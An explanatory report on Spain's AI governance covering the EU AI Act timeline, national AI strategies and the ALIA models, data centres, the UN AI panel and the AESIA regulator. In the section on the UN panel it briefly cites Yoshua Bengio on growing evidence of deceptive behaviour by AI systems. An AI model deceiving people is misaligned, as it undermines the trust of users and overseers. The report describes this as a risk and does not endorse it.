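# Spain's AI governance: the supervisory agency AESIA, the EU AI Act presidency and UN diplomacy

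## What has Spain planned and built in AI since 2020?

Spain governs artificial intelligence through European law, national strategies and a specialised regulator. The government founded the regulator, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA), in 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, which the agency would enforce. Spain chaired the Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate legislation, when negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. Spanish diplomats later helped negotiate the United Nations resolution that created two global AI bodies. A bill to complete AESIA's powers reached Spain's Congress in June 2026, five months before the general election of 29 November. Over the same years, the state funded language models and a supercomputer, and private companies announced far larger investments in data centres.

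### The AI Act and its dates

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts uses of AI by the harm they can do. It bans some practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It allows high-risk systems under strict conditions. These include systems used in areas the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, public benefits or policing, and those that serve as a safety part of a regulated product. The provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, must test it, document it and manage its risks. The deployer, who uses it in a professional or official capacity, must follow the instructions and have a competent person oversee it. Lighter transparency duties also apply to systems that are not high-risk. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and makers of image and text generators must mark the output as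 artificial.

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, with duties on documentation, copyright and safety. The European Commission supervises these models through its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities handle most other supervision, and can inspect AI systems in use or on sale and order corrections or penalties.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages, as the law firm Cooley explains. The heaviest stage, the rules for high-risk systems, was due on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through the "Digital Omnibus on AI", Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, as the law firm Cuatrecasas noted in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later. The official EU statement, the EEAS's *Artificial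 Intelligence*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products. The stand-alone group includes AI in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so the rules for the systems most likely to affect an ordinary Spaniard were delayed by 16 months. The Omnibus also bans AI practices that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and it widens the AI Office's enforcement role, as the law firm Orrick set out in *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

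| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans; the marking duty for generators already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside products |

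In December 2026, the bans apply to Spanish companies and ministries, but the high-risk duties for hiring or benefits algorithms are still a year away.

### Two strategies and their money

In late 2020, before the EU AI Act, the Spanish government presented its national AI strategy, the Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ENIA), with six axes and 30 actions. Newsbook (2022) listed the strategy's aims: scientific excellence, skilled jobs, a wider reach for the Spanish language, humanist values in AI and a more modern economy. The axes covered research, skills, data and computing infrastructure, adoption by companies, adoption by the public administration, and an ethical and legal framework, which led to the creation of AESIA.

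ESMARTCITY (2020) reported that the government had promised €600 million in public investment for ENIA from 2021 to 2023, and that a public-private fund called Next Tech would add more. The 2021 state budget provided €330 million for AI and the data economy. Much of this money came from the EU, which borrowed jointly after the pandemic to finance national recovery plans. The Spanish government's *Componente 16* is the chapter of Spain's plan devoted to ENIA.

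Spain's actual AI spending is harder to trace than the funding it promised. The Spanish government (2023) reported in May 2023 that the measures it had launched in 2021 and 2022 were already financing important projects. Two weeks later, the cabinet considered transferring €32 million from AI budget lines to the Ministry of Universities, which Spain's Finance Ministry (2023) described as the ideal department to carry out the work. Ministers were therefore still deciding who would spend part of the money in the last of ENIA's three funded years.

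The Council of Ministers approved a successor, the Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024, on 14 May 2024. By then generative AI had changed the subject, and in the full text, *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024*, Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation compared the upheaval to the great industrial revolutions. The strategy has three axes:

- strengthening the means of developing AI, chiefly supercomputing, language models and talent;
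- spreading AI through companies and the public administration;
- making AI transparent, responsible and humanistic, the axis to which AESIA belongs.

The government allocated €1.5 billion to its 2024 Artificial Intelligence Strategy for 2024 and 2025. This was in addition to €600 million "already mobilized", mainly from the recovery plan, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *The Government approves the Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024). "Mobilized" can include money offered in open calls for proposals as well as money already paid out, so the combined €2.1 billion is a measure of intended spending. One of the more concrete items was €90 million to upgrade MareNostrum 5, the supercomputer in Barcelona, listed in the government's summary slides, *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (2024).

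European funding also came with a deadline. In June 2025 the Commission advised governments to keep only those measures in their recovery plans that they were sure to finish by 31 August 2026, because they would lose the funding for unfinished ones. Spain revised its plan accordingly, and the revision affected individual projects. The *Resolución de 27 de marzo de 2026* (2026), published in the state gazette (BOE), contains an extension that gave the language-model teams until 30 June 2026 to complete work they had agreed to finish by the first quarter of the year.

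In July 2021, between the two strategies, the government published a Charter of Digital Rights. Its chapter on AI covers non-discrimination, transparency, and a right to ask for human supervision and to contest automated decisions. The Charter is not binding and creates no new rights that citizens could enforce in court. The government offered it as a guide for later laws.

### ALIA, the public language models

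ALIA, the most visible result of the strategies, is a family of open models for text, speech and machine translation. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), a public research centre, coordinates it. The government wanted models that work well in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician, whereas commercial developers train mostly on English. Spanish has more than 600 million speakers, according to datos.gob.es in *First AI language models available in the four official languages*, and is the second most used language on the internet, according to ESMARTCITY (2025), so large developers have a strong commercial reason to support it. The argument for public money is stronger for Basque and Galician, which have far less text online and far fewer customers. The government also wanted control over the technology. The BSC, in *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure*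 (2025), presented the project as wholly publicly funded and as a gain for Spanish and European "technological sovereignty".

The central model, ALIA-40b, has 40.4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) trained it from scratch on MareNostrum 5, which it hosts and operates as part of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme. The part of the machine suited to AI has 4,480 Nvidia chips in 1,120 nodes, and the training run used up to 2,048 of the chips, according to BSC's *ALIA-40b Model Card*. The run covered 9.37 trillion tokens, or word fragments, in 35 European languages and 92 programming languages. In the first stage, the developers halved the weight of English and code and doubled that of Spain's official languages. More than half of the corpus came from Colossal OSCAR, a large collection of web pages. Smaller sources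 included Spanish laws, parliamentary records and court orders. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, alter and sell the model, and BSC also publishes the training scripts.

The first release, in January 2025, got bad press. González (2025), in *The Government Unveils ALIA, Its AI That Warns 'It Is Not Safe'*, reported that it was months late and did not recognise Pedro Sánchez, the prime minister who had just announced it. Part of the explanation is that ALIA-40b is a base model, which only continues a text. BSC warns users that the model has not yet been tuned to follow instructions or avoid unsafe answers. In December 2025, Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2025) announced the release of a 40-billion-parameter version that can hold a conversation; the earlier conversational model had 7 billion parameters. BSC has since issued improved versions, the latest in June 2026.

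Its documentation, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA-40b-instruct-2606*, describes how the developers turned the base model into an assistant. They trained it on 714,000 sample conversations, then on some 70,000 pairs of answers in which one was better than the other. English accounts for 46% of the conversations and Spanish for 19%. By the documentation's dataset counts, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese company's model, wrote, altered or translated roughly three quarters of the conversations. It also graded the answers for the pairs. BSC discloses all this and publishes the datasets, which few commercial developers do, and nobody can cut off its access to DeepSeek's model because the company releases it openly. Even so, relying so heavily on a Chinese model for training weakens the sovereignty argument.

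BSC's own tests of the June 2026 version gave mixed results. Human raters scored it 86 out of 100 for following instructions, though on only 20 prompts. An OpenAI model acting as judge gave it 69 on a larger set of 270. It did poorly at producing structured output for other software, scoring 62 for JSON and 26 for XML. Attempts to provoke unsafe answers succeeded 4.5% of the time on average. The developers say the model cannot act as an autonomous agent, may fail at multi-step reasoning, and should not be used in critical applications without extensive testing.

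Outside comparisons of ALIA with other models are few, and mostly unfavourable. *LLM performance on mathematical reasoning in Catalan language* tested ALIA, DeepSeek and other leading models on high-school problems in Catalan from the Kangaroo mathematics competition, and ALIA did worst. The result is disappointing because Catalan is one of the languages ALIA was built for, although mathematics is also where a model without special training in reasoning performs worst. *Models d'intel·ligència artificial en català per a usar en local*, a guide by Softcatalà, an association that promotes Catalan in software, recommends open models for using Catalan on a personal computer. In September 2026 it recommended Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma for a machine with 8 gigabytes of memory. ALIA-40b is too large for such a machine, since its weights would fill 20 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter,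 but BSC's smaller models would fit.

BSC replies that its models should be compared with open models of the same size. Gonzalez-Agirre, Pàmies, Llop and colleagues (2025), in *Salamandra Technical Report*, describe the family's 2, 7 and 40-billion-parameter models and call their performance competitive on that basis. BSC's 7-billion model did worse than its rivals in at least one later test, reported in *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a model for European Portuguese. It scored 34 on open exam questions, against 56 for EuroLLM-9B, another fully open European model, and 77 for Qwen 3-8B. Portuguese was never BSC's priority, and the test left out the 40-billion model, so the result is only weak evidence of how well ALIA performs in Spanish. For now, ALIA's openness is the best reason to want it, and the evidence for its quality comes mainly from its developers.

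Public bodies are the intended customers. At the launch the government announced the first pilots, an internal assistant for the tax agency and a tool to help family doctors detect heart failure early. By December 2025 the ministry was describing uses in law, citizen services, emergencies and news verification, and said the model's development was continuing. In March 2026 more than 1,000 people took part in a public contest to find and correct the model's faults, according to *More than 1,000 people collaborate in the challenge to align ALIA* (2026), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation. But pilots and contests are weak evidence of use. The June 2026 model's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, showed 1,059 downloads in a month.

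This work has been cheap. El Periódico de Ceuta reported that the ministry announced an initial investment of €10.1 million. That is less than 1% of the 2024 strategy's budget. In August 2024 the ministry authorised €8.43 million of recovery money for BSC to do the language work. The agreement in the BOE divides €7.66 million among BSC and the universities of the Basque Country, Santiago de Compostela, Alicante and Jaén, including €5.44 million for staff. It has no line for computing time, so the models cost more than this. These figures are budgets, for which the partners had to provide quarterly accounts and a final audit. There is one figure for money received, from Galicia. Praza Pública's *O Estado garante máis fondos "para seguir apoiando unha intelixencia artificial en galego"* (2026) put the state's payments to the project there at €3.4 million by April 2026. The state secretariat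 for AI promised to continue its support and asked the Galician government to contribute too.

### Data centres in Aragón

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division, was one of the ministry's partners in the March 2026 contest, and its own plans in Spain are much larger than ALIA. They centre on Aragón, a dry, thinly populated region in the northeast with cheap land and plenty of wind and solar power. Amazon has run data centres at three sites there since November 2022, and in May 2024 it announced plans to invest €15.7 billion in the region by 2033. The same year, Microsoft announced an investment of €6.69 billion and the investment firm Blackstone announced one of €7.5 billion. The three investments total almost €30 billion, about twenty times the funding for the 2024 strategy, but they are spread over a much longer period and are meant for cloud computing in general as well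 as AI.

Announcements like these don't commit anyone to a timetable. Each site needs planning permission, a grid connection and then servers before it can operate. Amazon's three original sites came from an earlier, much smaller plan of €2.5 billion. Amazon estimated that its 2024 plan would support an average of 6,800 full-time jobs a year in Aragón, but that figure includes construction workers and suppliers, and a finished data centre employs few people.

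The regional government has welcomed the companies and given their projects a "general interest" status that speeds up permits. Opponents, including the campaign group Tu Nube Seca Mi Río ("your cloud is drying up my river"), object to the electricity and water the centres will use. The Guardian and the investigative newsroom SourceMaterial reported in April 2025 that Amazon's planned centres would use more electricity than all of Aragón used at the time. The centres were licensed to use about 756,000 cubic metres of water a year, roughly enough to irrigate 233 hectares of maize, and Amazon had also asked for 48% more water at its existing sites. Amazon has responded with a pledge that by 2030 it will return more water to communities than its data centres use. The objection about electricity looks more serious. Farms in Aragón irrigate hundreds of thousands of hectares, so the licensed water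 is a small share of the region's use, though it may matter a lot to a particular town in a drought. Doubling electricity demand would require new power lines and generation across the region, and households and other industries have reason to ask who will pay for them.

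## What did Spain do in the EU AI Act talks and at the United Nations?

Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU from July to December 2023, when the Council and the European Parliament agreed on the AI Act. They negotiated in a trilogue, the closed talks in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the text of a law. The presidency speaks for all 27 governments, within a mandate they have set. To concede more, it needs permission from their ambassadors in Brussels, and the final deal needs the support of at least 15 countries with at least 65% of the EU's population. Spain therefore could not simply pursue its own preferences, but a presidency has influence over the result because it drafts the compromise texts and decides what the negotiators discuss and when.

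The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and both the Council, which represents the member governments, and Parliament had set their positions before Spain took over the talks. The Council adopted its mandate, called a general approach, on 6 December 2022, according to the Brussels news service Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts its position on artificial intelligence legislation*. Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*. Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, led for the Council. Brando Benifei of Italy and Dragoș Tudorache of Romania led for Parliament.

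The last round began at 3 pm on Wednesday 6 December and ran for 22 hours before the negotiators stopped to rest. By then they had settled the rules for general-purpose models, Agence Europe reported. They returned on Friday 8 December, mainly to discuss policing, and announced a deal shortly before midnight.

### Live facial recognition

Remote biometric identification means recognising people from a distance, usually by matching faces on camera against a database. Parliament wanted to ban all live use in public places, while the governments wanted exceptions so that police could look for a missing child or a terrorism suspect.

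The governments got their exceptions, with conditions. Police may use live identification to search for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or another specific threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes such as murder and rape. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, though in an emergency police may start first and request approval within 24 hours. Police can use it only in countries that have passed a law allowing it. The rules for searching recorded footage are looser.

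Parliament gained several other bans in the same deal. ERA Portal Austria's *Council and EP reach agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) lists bans on biometric categorisation (using people's bodily data to sort them by traits such as race or religion), indiscriminate collection of face images from the internet, and emotion recognition at work or in school.

Amnesty International said the EU had set a devastating precedent for the world by not banning live recognition completely. Its objection is hard to dismiss, because a camera looking for one suspect has to scan everybody who walks past. The limits on what the technology can be used for reduce how often that happens, but don't protect passers-by when it does. But Parliament's full ban had no realistic prospect of a majority among the governments, and without a deal there would have been no EU-wide limit written specifically for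 this technology.

### General-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models. The governments adopted their mandate days after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and it left most of the detail on general-purpose AI for later. Parliament went further in June 2023 and wanted developers of all foundation models to assess and reduce risks and check their training data. It also wanted makers of generative models to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

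In October the Spanish presidency suggested a tiered approach, with light duties for most models and heavier ones for the most powerful. The negotiators seemed close to agreeing on it when France, Germany and Italy objected. In November the three governments circulated a paper asking for codes of conduct instead of binding requirements, with no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Developers would publish technical sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*. Under the three governments' proposal, the law would regulate applications rather than the models themselves.

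They argued that the risk lies in how people use a model, and that early rules would burden the few European companies trying to catch up with American ones. Two of those companies, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, had lobbied for this position. Opponents argued that a company building a hiring tool on someone else's model can't inspect how the developer trained it, so a law that regulates only applications puts the duties on the party least able to meet them. A group of AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November to protest.

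The three countries needed only one ally to block the deal, because they hold nearly half of the EU's population and four governments representing more than 35% of it can block a law. They still did not get what they wanted. Every developer of a general-purpose model must provide technical documentation, respect copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level that few models had reached in 2023. The Act kept codes of practice as a way for companies to show that they meet binding duties. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. That is right about the principle, but the final duties for ordinary models are lighter than those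 Parliament proposed.

Neither camp was happy with the deal. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, complained within days that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced or invented. BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, thought the rules included too few safeguards for systems such as ChatGPT.

### How much credit belongs to Spain

In the Council of the EU's press release, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), Artigas called the agreement "a historical achievement" and said the presidency had kept an extremely delicate balance between innovation and fundamental rights. The governments had described their own mandate in nearly the same words a year earlier.

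Other parties supplied most of the Act's substance. The Commission designed the risk-based structure, Parliament insisted on binding rules for models, and the governments insisted on the police exceptions. Spain deserves partial credit for the tiered approach, which its presidency promoted in October and which survived in some form. Its clearest achievement was finishing the negotiations on time, when a more timid presidency might have left them to its successor. Parliament's last session before the June 2024 European elections was in April, so a failure in December would have left a few weeks to rescue the law, and three of the largest governments already opposed part of it.

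The December deal was a political agreement, and much of the legal text was still unwritten. Belgium took over the presidency in January 2024 and oversaw the drafting, while France held out for changes until the last days. The member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February. Parliament voted for the Act in March and the Council of the EU gave final approval in May, both during Belgium's term.

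### From an advisory report to a UN resolution

In October 2023, while Artigas was still negotiating in Brussels, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named her co-chair of his High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts. The other co-chair was James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Artigas left the Spanish government soon after the December deal but stayed on as co-chair.

The advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. It had counted seven recent international initiatives on AI governance outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, belonged to none of them. According to the UN's description of the Panel, the report proposed a scientific panel and a global policy dialogue. It also called for a fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity and a small AI office within the UN, but did not recommend an international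 agency with powers of its own.

Days later, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, and agreed to create both the panel and the dialogue. They left almost everything else undecided, including who would sit on the panel and who would choose its members. On 8 November 2024 the President of the General Assembly announced that Spain and Costa Rica would lead the talks to settle these questions, according to a letter from the two countries' ambassadors published by the United Nations (2024). As co-facilitators, Spain's Héctor Gómez and Costa Rica's Maritza Chan Valverde had a role much like a Council presidency's, writing the drafts and looking for a text that 193 countries could accept.

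The co-facilitators started with a fairly ambitious outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), published in February. It proposed that the panel issue early warnings about fast-moving technologies and that a selection committee oversee an open nomination process. The co-facilitators rewrote the text repeatedly over the following months, and neither idea made it into the final version. The two hardest questions were who would choose the experts and whether the dialogue would produce anything that governments had to negotiate.

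| Text (2025) | Who chooses the panel | What the dialogue leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; General Assembly elects 40 advisers | Co-chairs' summary |
| Revision 1, 15 May | Committee of 20, half elected by states and half named by the Secretary-General | Declaration by the Assembly when the dialogue meets in New York |
| Revision 2, 4 June | Secretary-General proposes 40 names; Assembly appoints them | Chapter on AI in the 2027 review of the Compact |
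| Revision 3, 24 June | Secretary-General proposes, Assembly appoints; at most two people per nationality | Assembly resolution on AI governance before the review |
| Revision 4, 17 July | Secretary-General proposes, Assembly appoints; at most two people per affiliation | Negotiated declaration |
| Adopted text, 26 August | Secretary-General proposes, Assembly appoints; at most two people per nationality or affiliation | Consultations to agree on "common understandings" |

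The first two rows are based on summaries by CADE, a civil society project on digital governance, in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*.

Few were satisfied with the June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025). *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), from the London-based rights group Global Partners Digital, called it a "clear regression" because it dropped the independent appointment committee and gave civil society a smaller part in the dialogue. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, would not support it either, but because they wanted governments in charge and more help with building their own AI capacity.

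In the next United Nations draft, the co-facilitators moved closer to the developing countries' position on capacity. They expanded the phrase "capacity gaps" into a passage about access to AI applications, high-performance computing and training, and added a paragraph requesting help from UN agencies. The draft also required candidates for the panel to disclose conflicts of interest, which the earlier one had only encouraged.

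On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez sent governments a fourth revision of the United Nations text under a silence procedure, meaning that it would stand unless somebody objected within one day (Chan Valverde, 2025). Somebody presumably objected, because a list of the drafts reproduced in World Telecom and Information Society Day's *AI governance cooperation* (2025) includes a fifth revision, dated 1 August. The biggest change between the fourth revision and the adopted text was the removal of the negotiated declaration.

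The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented the consensus as a sign of broad support in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Denmark, speaking for the EU, was also pleased, while Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, warned that the group's flexibility did not mean it had given up its priorities.

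### What the two bodies may do

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General picks the candidates from an open call, weighing expertise, region and gender and giving "due consideration" to those governments nominate. UN employees can't serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

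The Panel writes one report a year and can also publish shorter briefs. It summarises existing research and cannot recommend policies. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners then discuss the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days. Two co-chairs write a non-binding summary of the meeting. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue covers military AI.

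Neither body has its own budget. The UN must support them from existing resources, and governments, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, which must be public. This makes the Panel cheap to set up but easy to underfund. The General Assembly may reconsider both bodies' terms in 2027, when it reviews the Compact.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, explains the difficulty behind the selection rules. Governments want assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from politics to be believed. Spain and Costa Rica's solution was to let the Secretary-General choose the panel's members and the Assembly approve them. It worked, but it gave any government that disliked the project a chance to force a vote.

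### The first year

The United States used that opportunity on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly met to appoint the Panel. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to return to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Newsday reported that America's European allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 countries did not vote.

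Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, citing that member's links to a state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, Ukraine could not oppose one member without withholding support from the rest.

One member of the Panel, the physicist Román Orús, is Spanish. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation announced his appointment as further proof of Spanish leadership, along with a UN laboratory on AI governance in Valencia that the Spanish government is funding. Spain also hosted the Panel's first in-person meeting, in the lower house of parliament in Madrid on 22 April. Sánchez told the members that "silent colonialism" was under way, with the United States controlling 74% of the world's AI computing power and the EU less than 5%, according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026).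 He added that Spain did not want to take part in the AI race, although his government has paid for its own language models.

The Panel elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, as its co-chairs. It released a preliminary report on 1 July. The members stressed that governments need evidence to act on, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. In the accompanying press release, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems and said science could not currently guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm. The Panel is not permitted to recommend how to respond to such risks.

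The first Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* described it as the first international AI forum to give all 193 UN members a seat alongside companies and civil society. Of those members, 163 sent delegations, and more than 3,000 people attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. At the meeting, the UN proposed a pact to protect children from AI, which led the coverage in *La ONU propone un pacto para proteger a los menores* (2026) by Spain's public broadcaster, RTVE. RTVE called the meeting "driven by Spain" in its headline. Spain had helped create the Dialogue, but El Salvador and Estonia chaired this meeting.

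Less than two weeks earlier, the US government had rejected global governance of AI. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged countries to treat AI as an opportunity and to work through partnerships among market economies. The Dialogue's co-chairs conceded in their September summary that participants' views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

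South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They must also run the consultations on "common understandings", the phrase that replaced the declaration in the last weeks of Spain and Costa Rica's talks. If those consultations produce only generalities, the Dialogue will have few concrete results when the Assembly reviews the Compact in September 2027.

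### The military summit in A Coruña

Since the UN bodies cannot discuss military AI, governments have discussed it elsewhere, including at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023 and South Korea the second in 2024. Spain hosted the third on 4 and 5 February 2026 in A Coruña, where AESIA is based.

The summit produced a non-binding document, *Pathways to Action*, which affirms human responsibility for weapons that use AI and encourages testing, training and clear chains of command. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 endorsed it on the day, but the United States and China did not. Some delegates said tension between Washington and its European allies had made governments wary of signing joint texts, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

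More countries signed later, and the official list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) has 45 signatories, including France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Pakistan and Ukraine. India and Israel are not on it, nor are five EU members: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. In a commentary, RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, pointed out that the first summit's document had more than 50 endorsements and the second's more than 60. The United States, China or both had also endorsed each of those documents. RSIS thought it unclear whether there would be a fourth summit.

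## What can AESIA do, and what has it done?

AESIA had been operating for well over a year when A Coruña hosted the military summit. The cabinet chose the city as the agency's seat in December 2022, and the city council provided a building, La Terraza. Formally, the agency can inspect AI systems, punish offenders, run tests with developers and advise anyone who asks, but it has mostly given advice. It probably can't fine anyone until Spain passes a law on penalties.

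### An agency ahead of its law

AESIA began as a provision in the state budget for 2022, which authorised the government to propose a law creating it. A year later, Parliament authorised its creation in an act to promote start-ups. On 22 August 2023, the cabinet approved the agency's statute, published as BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023). Although it is called a statute, it is a government decree and not an act of parliament, which matters for the question of fines. The cabinet used an urgent procedure to be ready for the duties the AI Act would bring. The agency was also one of the reforms in Spain's EU recovery plan.

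The government presented AESIA as the first body of its kind in Europe, which is fair if that means an agency founded specifically to supervise AI. The Commission's proposal only required each country to select a supervisory authority, which could be an existing regulator. But Spain was not the first country to police AI. Italy's data protection authority had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023 under existing privacy law, whereas AESIA had to wait for the law it was meant to enforce.

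Until the EU rules arrived, the statute let AESIA offer companies a voluntary quality seal and issue non-binding opinions on their systems. Its powers over public bodies are stronger. It may examine the AI that public administrations use, even if no one has complained, and issue binding reports on whether a system may start or continue operating. Such a report could matter more than a fine to people affected by an official algorithm, but AESIA is not known to have issued one. It is also unclear how far this power extends to the regional governments, which run most of Spain's hospitals and schools, because the statute limits the agency to matters within the central state's competence. The health authorities keep their powers over medicines and medical devices, and the labour inspectorate keeps its powers over working conditions.

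The agency was slow to start. The statute required its governing council to meet within three months, by early December 2023, and appoint a director at that first meeting. The director was appointed in mid-June 2024, as the agency was beginning its work, according to Teinteresa's *España constituye el Consejo Asesor Internacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). The first director, Ignasi Belda, has since left. Alberto Gago had the job by September 2026 and said in an interview that AI was not out of control but needed more transparency to earn trust, according to Economía Digital's *El director de la Aesia* (2026).

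Two months after its first director's appointment, AESIA revised its opening plan, the *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024). The plan added several tasks to those in the statute. AESIA would set up an AI safety institute to study technical, systemic and ethical risks with similar institutes abroad. It would approve and supervise tests of AI systems in real conditions. It would serve as Spain's single contact point for the EU institutions under the AI Act.

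This was a long list for an agency that was still hiring. In March 2025 the director opened a competition for permanent contract staff. In October the examiners published the names of those who had passed the exam and gave them 20 working days to send in their documents, a deadline the agency then extended by ten days. On 20 February 2026, almost eleven months after the competition opened, the panel was still proposing candidates for exclusion, as AESIA's *Relación de personas aspirantes propuestos para excluir del proceso selectivo* (2026) shows. These recruits cannot work as inspectors, because the statute reserves the exercise of public authority for civil servants. AESIA therefore has to attract officials with inspection powers as well as technical specialists.

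Under AESIA's statute, the ministry's budget covers the agency's costs until Parliament approves a separate budget for it. Spain passed no new state budget for 2024 or 2025, so an arrangement the government had designed as temporary lasted at least two years.

### Who controls the agency

Critics often argue that AESIA can't be independent because it is attached to a ministry, and its statute mostly supports this criticism.

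AESIA's president is the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, a political appointee in the ministry. The president chairs a nine-member governing council and breaks ties. The other members are the agency's director, four officials from the same ministry, one each from the finance and industry ministries, and one outside expert. The minister appoints them. The president and the ministry's four officials form a majority even without the director. The council appoints and dismisses the director on the president's proposal. The statute sets no term of office for the director, does not specify grounds for dismissal, and requires the director to follow the ministry's guidelines.

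However, the statute commits the agency to "technical independence" and full autonomy in its work, and its inspectors are civil servants, who are hard to dismiss. There is no public evidence that a minister has stopped or steered a case, but there are also no known cases in which one could have done so.

The more practical worry is that AESIA's president is also the secretary of state, whose job is to promote AI. The secretary of state's department supports the public ALIA language models, so an AESIA inspector who found a fault in them would be reporting on the president's own project. AESIA's mandate contains a similar conflict. Besides supervising companies, the agency must stimulate the AI market and encourage innovation, and it may help distribute public funds.

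The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially, and the government has partly conceded that AESIA falls short. The 2026 bill, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026), would give oversight of AI used in border control to the data protection authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), and oversight of AI used in the courts to the governing council of the judiciary. The government explained in the preamble that the AI Act demands a special degree of independence in these areas. The bill would put AESIA in charge of AI designed to influence elections, but only once a new legal regime for the agency takes effect.

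Under the bill's second additional provision, AESIA would have full organisational and functional independence and would take no instructions from any public or private body when it inspects or imposes penalties. Its senior staff would be appointed through a transparent process for a fixed term and could be dismissed only on listed grounds. The agency would also have sufficient technical, financial and human resources.

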